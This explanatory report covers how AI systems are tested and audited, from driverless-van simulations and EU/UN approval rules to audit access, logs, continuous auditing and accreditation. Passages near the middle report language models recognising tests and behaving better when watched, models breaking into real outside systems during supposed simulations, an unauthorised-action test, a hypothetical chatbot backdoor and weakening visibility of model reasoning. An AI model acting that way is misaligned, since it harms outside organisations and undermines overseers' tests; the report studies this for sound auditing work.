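p̂ = (1/N) × Σ I(x_i) × f(x_i) / g(x_i),

where N is the number of simulated cases and x_i is one of them. I(x_i) is 1 if the van fails and 0 if it does not. The probability of the case is f(x_i) in traffic and g(x_i) in the simulation, so each failure counts less if the testers have made that kind of case more common.

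Suppose half of 10,000 simulated crossings are hard. The testers can expect about 100 failures, each with a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. The estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.0002 / 10,000, or two in a million. With 100 failures, the standard error is about 10% of the estimate. Without oversampling hard crossings, the testers would need about 5,000 times as many runs to see that many failures.

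That small error can be misleading. The testers saw no failures in 5,000 ordinary crossings, but by the 3/n rule the failure rate in those crossings could still be as high as 0.06%, which is 300 times the overall estimate. A single failure in an ordinary crossing would have a weight of about 2 and raise the estimate a hundredfold. The calculation is precise only for the cases the testers already suspected, so they still need to test very large numbers of ordinary cases.

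The estimate is also wrong if f is wrong. If hard crossings are five times as common in this town as f implies, the true failure rate is five times the estimate. If the testers never simulate a kind of case in which the van fails, such as a pedestrian in front of a low sun, weighting cannot correct the estimate. An auditor should therefore ask where f came from and which cases had no chance of being selected.

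### Sharing scenarios

If every manufacturer writes its own scenarios, approvals are hard to compare and each company has to discover the same dangers itself. The standards association ASAM publishes formats that let different simulators read the same scenario. OpenDRIVE describes the road, OpenSCENARIO describes how vehicles and people move, and OpenLABEL provides labels for describing and finding scenarios. In 2021, the University of Warwick and Deepen AI launched Safety Pool, a shared scenario database. Users can search it for scenarios that fit a vehicle's operational design domain.

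Two simulators can still produce different results from the same file, for example because they calculate tyre grip differently. A shared format makes such differences easier to find because testers can rule out the scenario as the cause.

Developers can also tune their software to a public database. To counter this, a test body can publish the logical scenario, so that everybody knows which dangers the test covers, and keep the concrete values secret until the test. A fixed set of photographs doesn't allow this. Under the EU rules, the approval authority already chooses the combinations of test parameters. But a developer could still neglect dangers that the database doesn't contain.

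### What EU and UN vehicle rules require

In the EU, manufacturers may use simulations as evidence for vehicle approval, but not as the only evidence. The authority must carry out or witness certain physical tests, including one with a pedestrian dummy crossing the road at 5 km/h if pedestrians could cross where the vehicle is designed to operate.

The manufacturer must also show that its simulator is credible by checking the program for errors, identifying which inputs affect the results most, comparing simulated tests with real ones, and estimating the remaining uncertainty. If that uncertainty is large, the manufacturer has to add a safety margin. Suppose the real van stops on average 0.3 metres closer to the dummy than the simulated one, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.4 metres. The manufacturer could then count a simulated run as a pass only if the van stops at least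 1.1 metres away (0.3 + 2 × 0.4).

Under the rules, the manufacturer decides how much the simulation may differ from reality and must justify that choice. The comparison between the two should also be broad enough to show that the simulator will work equally well in scenarios it doesn't cover. No finite number of comparisons can prove this, so the authority has to judge whether the new scenarios are similar enough to those already compared.

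The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) took the first step towards lifting the EU limit of 1,500 registrations a year for each type of fully automated vehicle. It starts with automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h. The regulation lists basic test scenarios and has the approval authority set the pass criteria. In one scenario, testers place an object in the car's path at up to eight kinds of location, such as behind a curve or at the foot of a ramp.

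The manufacturer specifies the size of the test object, which matches the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect. If a manufacturer specified the size of a six-year-old, the basic test would not show whether the car stops for a crawling baby. The authority can demand additional scenarios and should do so for public car parks.

The UN has since taken a less prescriptive approach. Its forum for vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation was not yet in force in early December. Participating countries have six months from 30 July to object, and more than a fifth of them would have to do so to block it (United Nations, 2026).

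GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports from the negotiations that the regulation relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, a structured safety argument and monitoring in use than on strict test methods and pass marks. According to Connected Automated Driving, manufacturers must show that their track and road tests, as well as their simulations, are credible. This makes sense because a track with perfect lane markings can be as unrealistic as a computer model.

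Assessors run their own tests to confirm the manufacturer's claims. A European Commission proposal from April 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), suggests that they choose scenarios based on the vehicle's functions, its operational design domain and the safety argument. They could run these tests in simulation, within the simulator's limits.

This approach can cope with new technology, but the results will be harder to compare because two manufacturers can choose different scenarios and thresholds and both present a convincing argument. Much will depend on how authorities interpret the rules, and a UN workshop was still discussing their practical application in October 2026. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement by the international federation of motoring organisations, calls the rules a beginning and not a definitive validation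 of the technology.

A Chinese method is much more detailed, at least for compliance with traffic rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *Innovation and Application of Testing Methodology on Traffic Rule Compliance* describes 12 driving tasks and 398 criteria, which testers check in simulations, on closed sites and on real roads. Such a list makes results easier to compare, but a car can obey every traffic rule and still drive dangerously.

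### What simulations miss

No database contains every dangerous situation. Statisticians can estimate how much is missing with the Good–Turing method, which uses the number of kinds of situation recorded exactly once. If engineers have recorded 10,000 situations, and 50 kinds occurred only once, about 50 / 10,000 = 0.5% of future situations will be of a kind they haven't seen. The figure depends on how finely they divide situations into kinds. It also assumes that traffic stays the same, but traffic may change once driverless vehicles are common.

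Manufacturers can add missing scenarios after release. The EU rules require them to report newly identified scenarios that affect safety, within a month if they had to fix a serious problem and otherwise once a year. Other manufacturers would benefit most if the authorities also added these scenarios to a shared database.

Simulated images can also differ from real ones in ways that people barely notice but that affect a neural network. KI-Absicherung, a German research project that ran from 2019 to 2022, made heavy use of computer-generated images in its work on safety arguments for networks that detect pedestrians. Engineers can change a generated pedestrian's clothing or position without changing anything else, and the labels are correct because the computer placed the pedestrian. But a network that recognises every generated pedestrian may still miss a real one in a shiny raincoat.

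Failures in simulation are more informative than passes because engineers can repeat a failure on a test track to find out whether it is real. They can't repeat a million passes, so they may never notice if the simulator is too easy.

This is most likely when the same company builds both the vehicle and the simulator. If its engineers have never thought about steam rising from a manhole, the driving software may mistake it for a wall, and the simulator will contain no steam, so more runs will not reveal the fault. An independent simulator would help, as long as its makers didn't use the same recordings and assumptions. The EU rules suggest comparing different models where possible, but do not require a simulator from outside the company.

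### Medicine and hiring

Stettinger, Weissensteiner and Khastgir (2024), in *Trustworthiness Assurance Assessment for High-Risk AI-Based Systems*, propose using operational design domains for all high-risk AI systems under the EU's AI Act. Providers would define where and how people may use a system, look for cases in which it fails, and test it with scenario databases and data sets. This would make a certificate more precise, because it would state the conditions it applies to. How much simulation can add depends on what people know about the field:

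| System | What testers can simulate fairly well | What they cannot simulate reliably |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless van | Speeds, distances, braking | Unusual behaviour and sensor effects that nobody has modelled |
| Skin-cancer app | Poor light, blur, camera angle | Rare or unfamiliar kinds of lesion |
| Hiring program | Applications that differ in name, age or career breaks | How well a rejected applicant would have done the job |
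| Office agent | Emails, files, permissions, software faults | How real colleagues react over months |

For the skin-cancer app, testers can darken a photograph of a confirmed melanoma and measure when the app stops recognising it. They have equations for braking, but none that predict what every melanoma looks like. An image generator could produce new melanomas, but it learns from existing photographs. If few of these show melanomas on dark skin, the ones it generates for dark skin may well be unrealistic, and these are the patients testers know least about.

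Testers can check a hiring program by submitting the same application with different names or ages and comparing the decisions. This test is inexpensive and can provide strong evidence of discrimination. It can't show that the program chooses good employees, because simulated applicants never start work. Hospitals and employers still need data from real patients and applicants, but they can use simulations to look for specific faults.

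### Simulated workplaces for software agents

Software agents are better suited to simulation, because testers can give them the same programs the agents would use at work. A simulated workplace might contain an email account, an accounting system, a folder of contracts and a payment system with no real money in it. Other programs, often language models, play the colleagues and customers.

The three levels of description also apply to AI agents. In a functional scenario, a supplier might ask the agent to pay future invoices into a new bank account. The logical scenario varies the amount, the urgency, the sender's address and whether a colleague is available to confirm the change. In a concrete scenario, the request concerns €18,000 and arrives on a Friday afternoon from an address with one wrong letter, while the colleague is on holiday. Testers then check the payment system to see whether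 any money moved, which is more reliable than reading the agent's own report.

The operational design domain would list the programs the agent may use, the largest payment it may make and the kinds of task it may accept. The equivalent of a safe stop is to not make the payment and ask a person. The payment system should enforce the payment limit, so that safety doesn't depend on the agent detecting that it has reached the limit.

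The arithmetic of rare failures also applies to AI agents. If an agent handles 3,000 simulated requests without a wrong payment, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%. At that rate, a company that processes 100,000 such requests a year would make about 100 wrong payments. This bound holds only if the simulated requests are a random sample of the real ones, which is unlikely when fraudsters invent new tricks.

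Simulated colleagues are probably the weakest part of these simulations. If the same language model plays both the agent and the colleague, both may make the same errors of judgment. Testers can use a different model for the colleague, or have people play the colleague in some tests.

### When a model recognises the test

A driverless car brakes the same way for a dummy as for a real pedestrian, unless its maker has programmed it to cheat. A language model, however, may recognise a test from clues such as an implausible company name or emails that all arrived in the same minute, and behave differently as a result. If a model makes unauthorised payments in 5% of real cases, but recognises 60% of the tests and always behaves well in those, the testers would measure a rate of 2%.

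A test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, because a model that treats the scenario as unreal may do things it would otherwise refuse to do.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of incidents in which its models broke into outside organisations' real systems during supposedly simulated security tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. OpenAI had earlier disclosed that its models had reached another company's systems during testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

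Anthropic first thought that its models attacked real systems because they mistook them for part of the exercise. On closer examination, it concluded that the models' reasoning was biased. Some explained away considerable evidence that the systems were real, and one recognised its target as a real company but assumed that it was part of the task. An auditor therefore can't rely on a model's stated beliefs to determine why it attacked a real system.

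Auditors learn more by changing the evidence a model sees and checking whether its behaviour changes. Anthropic restarted its models from points in the recorded tests, with clearer signs that the systems were real or that nobody had authorised the attack. One model attacked much less often when it saw signs that the attack was unauthorised. Another largely carried on until the evidence was unmistakable. Auditors could likewise run the payment request in an obviously artificial office and in a realistic one. If the results differ, neither rate is a safe basis for a certificate.

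If the results are the same, the model may have recognised both tests. Anthropic had this difficulty when it reconstructed one of the incidents. Newer models did harm less often than the model involved, but each time they did, they had first said that the surroundings were simulated. They were right, so Anthropic was cautious about what the result showed about real systems. Its earlier tests had also never combined mixed signs of whether the setting was real with a task that had no permitted solution. Anthropic has since added such a case, much as a car maker would add a newly discovered scenario.

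### Keeping a simulation separate from the real world

The incidents also show that safe testing depends on the test environment itself. A laboratory that tests helmets checks its apparatus before and after each series, and testers of agents should check just as routinely that the environment can't reach anything outside. They also need to block the internet connection, because telling the model that it has no access is not enough. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

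Some agents cannot be fully isolated because they have to be tested on the live internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave a model internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions there too. In such tests, the agent should be able to reach only the sites the task requires, and somebody outside the simulation should watch the agent and be able to cut it off at once.

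## What access, records and tools does an auditor need?

Simulations and hidden test sets show how a system behaves, but rarely why. An auditor can question a tax chatbot and discover that it gets deadlines wrong. To learn what causes the fault, and whether the developer already knew about it, the auditor also has to see the model's internals, the training data or the developer's records. The system will keep changing after the audit, so somebody has to keep updating those records and repeat parts of the examination.

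### Degrees of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. The table applies the main ones to the skin-cancer app.

| Access | What the auditor gets | A question it can answer | A question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The app's answers to any photographs the auditor submits | How many melanomas in this test set does the app miss? | Why does it miss them? |
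| Grey-box | Some internal values, such as the probability of each diagnosis | Do these probabilities match how often the app is right? | What in the photograph produced them? |
| White-box | All parameters, the signals inside the network, and the ability to retrain it | Can a barely visible change to a photograph reverse the diagnosis? | Did the test photographs also appear in the training data? |
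| Outside-the-box | Data, code, documents, internal test results and help from staff | Which patients are missing from the training data? | How does the finished app handle new photographs? |

One kind of access does not replace another. An auditor who has all the model's parameters still can't tell which clinics supplied the photographs, and one who has read all the documents but never run the app has to take the developer's test results on trust. Conversations with staff can fill gaps in both, for example by revealing that somebody removed the blurred photographs when no document mentions it.

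### Why queries alone fall short

In early 2024, outside auditors of the most capable models could do little more than query them. Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit needs more access than this.

Part of their argument is that white-box access is more efficient. The attack in BSI's traffic-sign audit relied on the gradient. With white-box access, a single backward calculation through the network gives the gradient for all 150,528 colour values of a small photograph. An auditor limited to queries could change one value at a time and watch how the app's stated probability changes, but this would take 150,529 queries for one step of the attack. Better methods need far fewer queries, but they still only approximate the gradient, which the developer could calculate exactly.

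Some faults are almost impossible to find by querying a system. Suppose a chatbot has a backdoor that activates when a message contains one particular eight-digit number. An auditor who tries a million different numbers has a 1% chance of finding it.

An auditor who can only send queries also can't tell which part of a product produced a response. If the tax chatbot refuses to explain how to forge a receipt, the refusal may come from the model or from a separate filter. The difference matters to any company that plans to use the same model without the filter.

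Developers train models not to use harmful abilities, but Casper and colleagues cite research that found further training on a few examples can bring those abilities back. An auditor who is allowed to retrain the model can check for this. The result matters most if the developer publishes the model's parameters, lets customers retrain the model or might have the parameters stolen.

White-box access can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might adapt its answers to the user's politics. An auditor limited to queries can only collect conversations in which this doesn't happen. An auditor with access to the internals can train a second program to predict from the model's internal signals whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the program does no better than chance, the model probably doesn't encode the user's politics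 and so can't adapt its answers to them, though the program may have been too weak to find the signal.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more weight on the advantages of querying a system. It describes such black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because it provides evidence about the actual system in use. The method works for any model and carries less risk than deeper access. A journalist in a study of audit tools, discussed later, warned that inside access "can actually be a trap", because companies control what visitors see.

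The two positions are compatible, since a minimum need not be sufficient. An auditor may be able to answer the main question about a hiring program by submitting the same application under different names. Checking a claim that a model cannot help anyone build a weapon requires much deeper access. Even full access does not make a large network understandable, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the methods for interpreting internals are imperfect. They also recommend that auditors always state what access they had and which methods they used. This would take almost no effort, and buyers need this information to interpret a certificate.

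### Protecting secrets during an audit

Developers worry that auditors could leak a model or reveal how it was built. A rival could then copy years of work, and criminals could use a stolen model without its safeguards. Developers may also prefer not to be examined closely, and they can refuse access where no law gives auditors a right to it. Casper and colleagues report that Google claimed, when lobbying on the AI Act in 2021, that there would always be better ways to verify performance than access to source code. They call the claim unsubstantiated.

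They propose three kinds of safeguard. The technical option is an interface through which auditors run their own analyses on the developer's servers but cannot copy the parameters. This is hard to build because harmless-looking results can reveal parameters. If an auditor learns that a signal of 0.5 enters a connection and 0.15 comes out, the parameter must be 0.3. Developers would therefore need a way to object to requests, and someone would have to settle disputes. Auditors could also develop their tests on a mock model and mock data, then have the developer run the finished tests on the real ones.

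The physical option is to let auditors work in a secure room at the developer's site. Similarly, the International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries who visit nuclear facilities. Working on site gives auditors more freedom than an interface does, but they have to travel, and the developer must provide the room and the computers.

The legal safeguards come from financial auditing: confidentiality agreements, training in handling sensitive information, and rules against conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues argue that these could reduce the risk from auditors to roughly the risk from the developer's own employees, whom competitors regularly try to recruit.

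In all these arrangements, the auditor has to know that the model on the server is the one the developer sells. The developer could calculate a fingerprint of the model file, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes, and the certificate could include it. A customer who runs the model on their own computer could then check that their copy's code matches the one on the certificate. Customers who use the model over the internet would still have to trust the developer to run the certified version.

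### Records that make a system traceable

Suppose the skin-cancer app misses a melanoma in March and the patient complains in October. By then the developer has updated the app four times. To reconstruct what happened, an auditor needs a series of linked records:

| Record | What it should contain | What the auditor can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Decision log | Time, input, answer and software version | What the app told this patient |
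| Version and change history | Which model, code and settings were in use when, what changed and who approved it | Which app she was using |
| Training record | Data set, settings and starting model for each training run | How that model came about |
| Data provenance | Where the photographs came from, who labelled them and how the developer processed them | Whether the data included lesions like hers |
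| Test reports | Test data, results and known weaknesses | Whether the developer knew of the problem |
| Development decisions | Options, reasons and the people involved | Why the developer released the app anyway |

If the decision log omits the software version, the auditor can't tell which of the five versions to examine, however good the other records are.

*Trustworthy AI Operations*, a white paper from Fraunhofer IAIS (Fink, Helmer and colleagues, 2026), shows how developers can produce such records as they work. It builds on machine learning operations, a common way to develop, test and run AI systems in a repeating cycle. It adds a short profile of the system, diagrams of its parts and data flows, a datasheet on the data, a catalogue of metrics, and decision records. The datasheet follows an earlier proposal by Gebru and colleagues, who wrote more than 50 questions for people who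 publish data sets, such as why they collected the data and what errors they know of.

A decision record has ten fields: ID, status, participants, context, decision, arguments, method, related decisions, related files and project phase. In the white paper's invented example, two people discuss whether a system could disadvantage certain groups. They rate the risk as medium and call for closer checks of the training data, the training process and the outputs. The record refers to three other records for these checks, so an auditor can follow the references to see whether anyone did them.

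BITMARCK, an IT company that serves more than 80% of Germany's statutory health insurers, has adopted the method. It divides each project into phases, from the first idea to regular operation. Teams work through the relevant decision records at the start of a phase and must meet the quality criteria on a checklist before moving on. The company replaced most of the datasheet's open questions with checkboxes and tables, which are quicker to fill in and easier for its data protection officers to read.

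One data scientist described the first round of decision records as an enormous amount of work, partly because some questions had no obvious connection to the project. The next phase was easier because most of it built on earlier answers. BITMARCK warns against filling in the records shortly before the end of a phase, because teams may then only justify what they have already done. An auditor can check for this by comparing the dates of the records with the dates of the code changes.

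The white paper calls the method an effective framework, but its evidence is thin. A BITMARCK employee wrote the case study, which gives no figures on the time teams spent, the faults they found or how the systems performed in audits. The case study does show that a company in a heavily regulated field can fit these records into its normal work.

### Logs and the draft European standard

A log automatically records events while a system runs. For the face-verification gate, each entry could contain the time, the software version, the similarity level, the score, the gate's decision and the guard's. The owner could calculate the drift and the override rate from these entries. But the log would also show when each employee came to work, so the owner has to limit who can read it and how long it is kept.

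There is no finished European standard for AI logs. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), or prEN 18229-1, is a draft that went to national standards bodies for comment in May 2026. The Serbian standards institute's entry for the draft, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), lists 27 July as the end of the comment stage. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft contains terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance, mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. Because it applies to all sectors, the makers of a gate and of a medical app will probably still have to decide for themselves which events matter most to log.

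A companion international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, describes common logging capabilities and a model for organising the logged information, for use with a risk management system. Smith explains in *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) that both standards serve Article 12 of the AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. By June 2026, the international standard had reached its final draft, but neither standard was finished. Until both are finished, two makers of entrance gates can keep logs that an auditor can't easily compare.

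Auditors need more detailed logs for agents, showing which tools the agent used, with whose permission, and what changed as a result. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a model's written reasoning is becoming a less complete record, because models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Auditors therefore also need logs from the connected tools, such as the payment system, and the agent must not be able to edit them.

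### Which audit tools are missing?

Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, examined what auditors have to work with. They held 27 interviews with 35 people who build audit tools or carry out audits, at 24 organisations including technology companies, government agencies, universities and newsrooms. They also collected 390 tools, counting guidelines and checklists as well as software, and sorted them by the stage of an audit they support:

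| Stage | What the tools do | Tools | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms discovery | Help auditors decide what to investigate | 43 | AI Incident Database |
| Standards | Help set and manage criteria | 184 | Microsoft's AI Fairness Checklist |
| Transparency infrastructure | Give controlled access to models and data | 12 | NIST's face recognition tests |
| Data collection | Gather evidence without the developer's help | 42 | Selenium, which automates a web browser |
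| Performance analysis | Measure and explain behaviour | 116 | Fairlearn, which measures fairness |
| Audit communication | Present results to a wider audience | 2 | Google's Facets, which displays data sets |
| Advocacy | Help people act on the results | 13 | Para, which helps gig drivers avoid bad offers |

The numbers add up to more than 390, presumably because some tools support several stages. Most tools help auditors set criteria or measure performance, and far fewer help with finding out who has been harmed, getting access, reporting results or making sure that something changes. The researchers searched specifically for more examples in the categories where they had found few, so the shortage is probably real. But they searched in English and stopped in September 2023, so they will have missed tools from other regions and newer ones for language models.

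Auditors may still lack what they need despite the large number of tools. The standards category includes 75 statements of principles and similar documents, but some interviewees found such material too vague. Others doubted whether popular methods for explaining models were valid. Ojewale and colleagues found only two tools for qualitative analysis and none for managing and cleaning audit data. A government auditor said that 90% of the work was finding out what the tables and columns in the data meant. Auditors would save much of this time if developers kept better records.

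Access was one of auditors' most common complaints. For-profit companies had built 75% of the tools for controlled access, and auditors worried that those companies would decide what outsiders could see. Some companies also ask auditors to disclose in advance what they want to investigate. Collecting data independently avoids this but can provoke retaliation. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were studying its advertising with data that users had donated.

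*Technical AI Governance in Practice*, an ICML workshop abstract on the same study, adds that evaluation tools often work in only one language. An auditor may therefore have many tools for testing the tax chatbot in English but hardly any for testing it in the languages seasonal workers speak.

### When the system changes after approval

A certificate describes one version of a system. The developer may later retrain the model, rewrite the instructions it receives, add documents for it to search or connect it to new tools. A company that rents its model from a supplier may not notice when the supplier replaces it. Even if the system stays the same, the tax chatbot can become wrong when a new tax law takes effect on 1 January.

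There are three main ways to deal with this:

| Approach | What starts a new check | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic re-audit | A date | People can re-examine everything, including the criteria | A fault can go unnoticed for months |
| Triggered re-audit | A change on an agreed list | Auditors concentrate on what has changed | It misses changes that nobody listed or noticed |
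| Continuous auditing | Automatic checks while the system runs | It can reveal problems within hours or days | It covers only what a program can check |

TÜV AUSTRIA's yearly checks are an example of the first approach. If faults arise at random times and only the yearly check reveals them, they go undetected for six months on average.

Whether an update triggers a re-audit depends on how the list defines a change. Suppose the skin-cancer app finds 90% of melanomas, and the developer must call the auditors if an update lowers this rate by more than one percentage point from the previous version. Ten updates that each lower the rate by half a point would bring it down to 85% without a re-audit. If the rule compares each update with the certified version, the third update triggers a re-audit. But in a test set with 1,000 melanomas, half a point is only five photographs, so random variation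 can easily mask such a loss or produce an apparent one.

Automatic checks, by contrast, can raise too many alarms. Fink and colleagues suggest the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for detecting changes in numerical data. It measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, such as those of the gate's similarity scores in two different months. With 60,000 entries in each month, a gap of more than about 0.8 percentage points is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A few more people wearing scarves in winter could cause a gap that size. The owner should therefore set the alarm by how large a change would matter, not by statistical significance alone.

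In the white paper, crossing a threshold can alert people, start retraining or bring in more data. Automatic retraining is risky for a certified system because it replaces the model that the auditors examined. It would be safer to keep the new model out of use until it passes the same tests as the certified version.

For most products, a combination of regular testing and audits looks best. The developer could run an agreed set of tests after every change, call in the auditors when the results or the purpose of the system change noticeably, and have a full audit at fixed intervals. An agent should also need a new audit when it gets a new tool, because an agent that could only read invoices becomes much more dangerous once it can pay them.

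### Designs for continuous auditing

*AuditMAI* (Waltersdorfer, Sabou and colleagues, 2024) proposes a blueprint for continuous auditing. It defines a system as auditable if an auditor can get accurate and relevant records to answer specific questions about it. The requirements come from workshops in two industrial projects.

One project, with a federal agency, concerned a program that extracts key information from environmental permits. The auditors wanted to know, for example, whether a particular run had succeeded and how the program's confidence changed over time. The other concerned a platform on which small companies store health data for research. The auditors asked whether the platform had checked patients' consent and which software an analyst had used.

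Both projects needed to identify the relevant records, collect them from very different programs, do so automatically, and let people without much technical knowledge search them. The blueprint turns this into four steps:

1. Define the goal of the audit, describe the system and choose the questions.
2. Decide which records can answer them and set up their collection.
3. Collect the records automatically while the system runs.
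4. Analyse them, report the results and start again.

A knowledge base of audit questions, documentation standards and tools supports these steps, and the blueprint describes a software service for each step. For the skin-cancer app, an auditor might ask every night whether all answers came from the approved version. The software would compare the version numbers in the decision log with the one on the certificate and report any that differed.

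The AuditBox prototype implements part of the blueprint. In 2024, Waltersdorfer and colleagues still planned to extend it to all four steps and evaluate the whole design. The questions from their projects are also relatively easy to answer, because an auditor can check directly in a log whether a consent check took place. It is harder to determine whether the program extracted the right information from a permit. The permit project also recorded users' corrections, which give some indication.

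The February 2026 paper *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* deals with agents inside organisations. Employees can create agents quickly, and those agents can start other, short-lived agents, so auditors can't keep up by reviewing each one separately. The paper borrows a method from cybersecurity, where companies monitor their protective measures continuously instead of relying on occasional checklists.

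TAIP links each legal duty to a claim, a risk, a control and the evidence that the control works. Suppose a company claims that its agents never pay more than €5,000 without a person's approval. The control is a block in the payment system, and the evidence is a regular comparison of payments with approvals. Software records a pass or a fail for this check, then combines it with the results of other checks to produce a result for the whole system and then for the organisation. If the check fails, the company can no longer rely on its claim.

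Combining so many results is difficult. With 200 agents and 50 checks each, a false failure rate of 0.1% would produce about ten false alarms every time the checks ran, so an organisation that had to pass every check would almost never pass. A plain pass or fail result would also be the same for one late approval as for a hundred missing ones, so the organisation would still have to rank the failures by the harm they could do.

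The paper applies the TAIP framework to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, by mapping the Australian government's AI guardrails to a Copilot deployment. TAIP reached the "posture-ready" level on a benchmark of assurance frameworks, but the same researchers designed TAIP and the benchmark. Neither exercise measures whether continuous checks find more faults than ordinary audits, or find them sooner. A company could test this by planting known faults in some of its agents and recording when each method detected them.

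## Who is fit to audit, and who checks the auditors?

An auditor with full access and complete records can still reach the wrong conclusion, either because nobody on the team understands the records or because the auditor would lose a client by reporting honestly. Training can deal with the first problem. The second depends on who chooses, pays and supervises the auditor, and AI auditing has few rules about this.

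### What an audit team has to know

*Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) lists what an AI audit requires: knowledge of auditing, the client's industry, general IT, AI techniques, ethics and the law, as well as the ability to communicate with everyone involved. Hardly anyone has all of this, so auditors need to work in teams. For the skin-cancer app, each specialist might notice a different fault:

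| Expertise | What this person might notice |
|---|---|
| Dermatology | The test photographs leave out the kinds of melanoma that doctors most often miss |
| Machine learning | Photographs of the same mole are in both the training and the test data |
| Statistics | Twenty melanomas on dark skin are too few for a reliable detection rate |
| Security | An attacker could replace the model through the update server |
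| Law | Patients agreed to treatment but not to this use of their photographs |
| Auditing | The test report names no software version, so it may describe an older app |

AI auditors could borrow from financial auditing's existing training system. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) lists three requirements for auditors: professional ethics, knowledge of the subject, and rigorous procedures with quality control. Existing accounting standards explain how to judge evidence and identify the risk of serious misstatements. AI auditors would also have to learn technical testing and AI risk management.

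Research on AI audits often does not specify who the auditor should be. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed work on audits of AI as part of larger systems and found more than 28 approaches aimed at 33 qualities. Most of the audits had no external, independent auditor, and over half of the documents specified no auditor role. In US aviation, by contrast, outside auditors must complete training in a particular quality standard. More than 66% of the audits in the review were concepts or proposals, so commercial practice may differ.

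Buyers could judge an audit better if they knew who had done it. *Audit Cards* (2025) recommends that reports describe the auditors' expertise, experience, formal qualifications and perspectives. Adding this information takes almost no effort, and a hospital could learn from it, for example, that nobody on the team had ever assessed a medical product.

The audited company needs competent people too. Owotogbe and colleagues conclude that the company should define who is responsible for acting on findings, who has authority to decide, and how to handle disagreements. Even an excellent audit may change nothing if nobody at the developer can delay a release.

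There may also be too few auditors. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* assumes that few people in Japan have the necessary skills, and calls for new qualification requirements for individuals and audit organisations. To illustrate with invented numbers, a team of six that spends 15 working days on each audit and works 200 days a year can do about 13 audits. Auditing 1,000 systems every year would take 75 such teams, or 450 people. AI developers would want to hire many of the same specialists.

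### How accreditation works

Accreditation is the usual way to check the auditors. A company that wants to certify AI management systems goes through roughly these steps:

1. It applies to an accreditation body, such as DAkkS in Germany or UKAS in Britain, and names the standards it wants to certify against.
2. Assessors read its procedures, check how it selects and trains auditors, and look for conflicts of interest.
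3. They visit its offices and examine its files.
4. They accompany its auditors to a client and watch them work.
5. The company corrects any faults, and people who took no part in the assessment decide whether to accredit it.
6. The accreditation body repeats parts of the assessment at intervals. It can restrict, suspend or withdraw the accreditation.

Each EU country has one national accreditation body, which is not allowed to make a profit or compete with the companies it accredits. These bodies evaluate one another. An accreditation covers only the activities it names, so a company accredited to certify quality management has not shown that it can certify AI management.

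Assessors who watch an audit can judge whether the auditors ask sensible questions, but they cannot tell what the auditors missed unless they already know the system's faults. A proficiency test in which auditors examine a model with planted faults would better show what they miss.

Accreditation can also delay certification, because certifiers may have to wait until the accreditation body has its criteria and experts ready. The association of TÜV companies, TÜV-Verband, wants the EU to address accreditation in the current revision of its general product rules. Its position paper, *Akkreditierungs-Readiness als Voraussetzung für einen funktionierenden EU-Binnenmarkt* (2026), calls readiness for accreditation a precondition for a working single market.

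### ISO/IEC 42006 and the limits of a management certificate

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for organisations that audit and certify AI management systems. It supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifying management systems, and gives accreditation bodies a common basis for judging whether a certifier knows enough about AI. The European version is still a draft. Germany's standards institute, DIN (2026), published it in July 2026 and accepted comments until 24 September.

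The standard does not cover product certification, for which certifiers follow ISO/IEC 17065. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), people often mistake management system certificates for product certificates. The maker of the skin-cancer app can get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from an accredited certifier even if neither the certifier nor the accreditation body has tested whether the app recognises melanomas.

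The PIP breast implant scandal shows how much can go wrong in this gap. PIP, a French company, filled implants with industrial silicone not approved for medical use. TÜV Rheinland had audited the company's quality system, but EU rules did not generally require it to test the implants, and PIP hid the evidence before announced visits. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. In 2013, the European Commission recommended that auditors of medical device makers also make unannounced visits and check product samples.

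An AI auditor could buy an ordinary customer account and test the app without telling the maker. This would show whether customers get the version the auditor approved.

### When the client pays the auditor

Companies that want a certificate usually choose and pay the certifier. A certifier with 20 equally large clients loses 5% of its income if one of them leaves after a failed audit, while the harm from an undeserved pass falls mostly on other people. When the evidence is ambiguous, even an honest certifier will find it easier to decide in favour of a client who may come back next year. A good reputation is also worth money, but buyers can only punish lenient certifiers if they find out about the mistakes.

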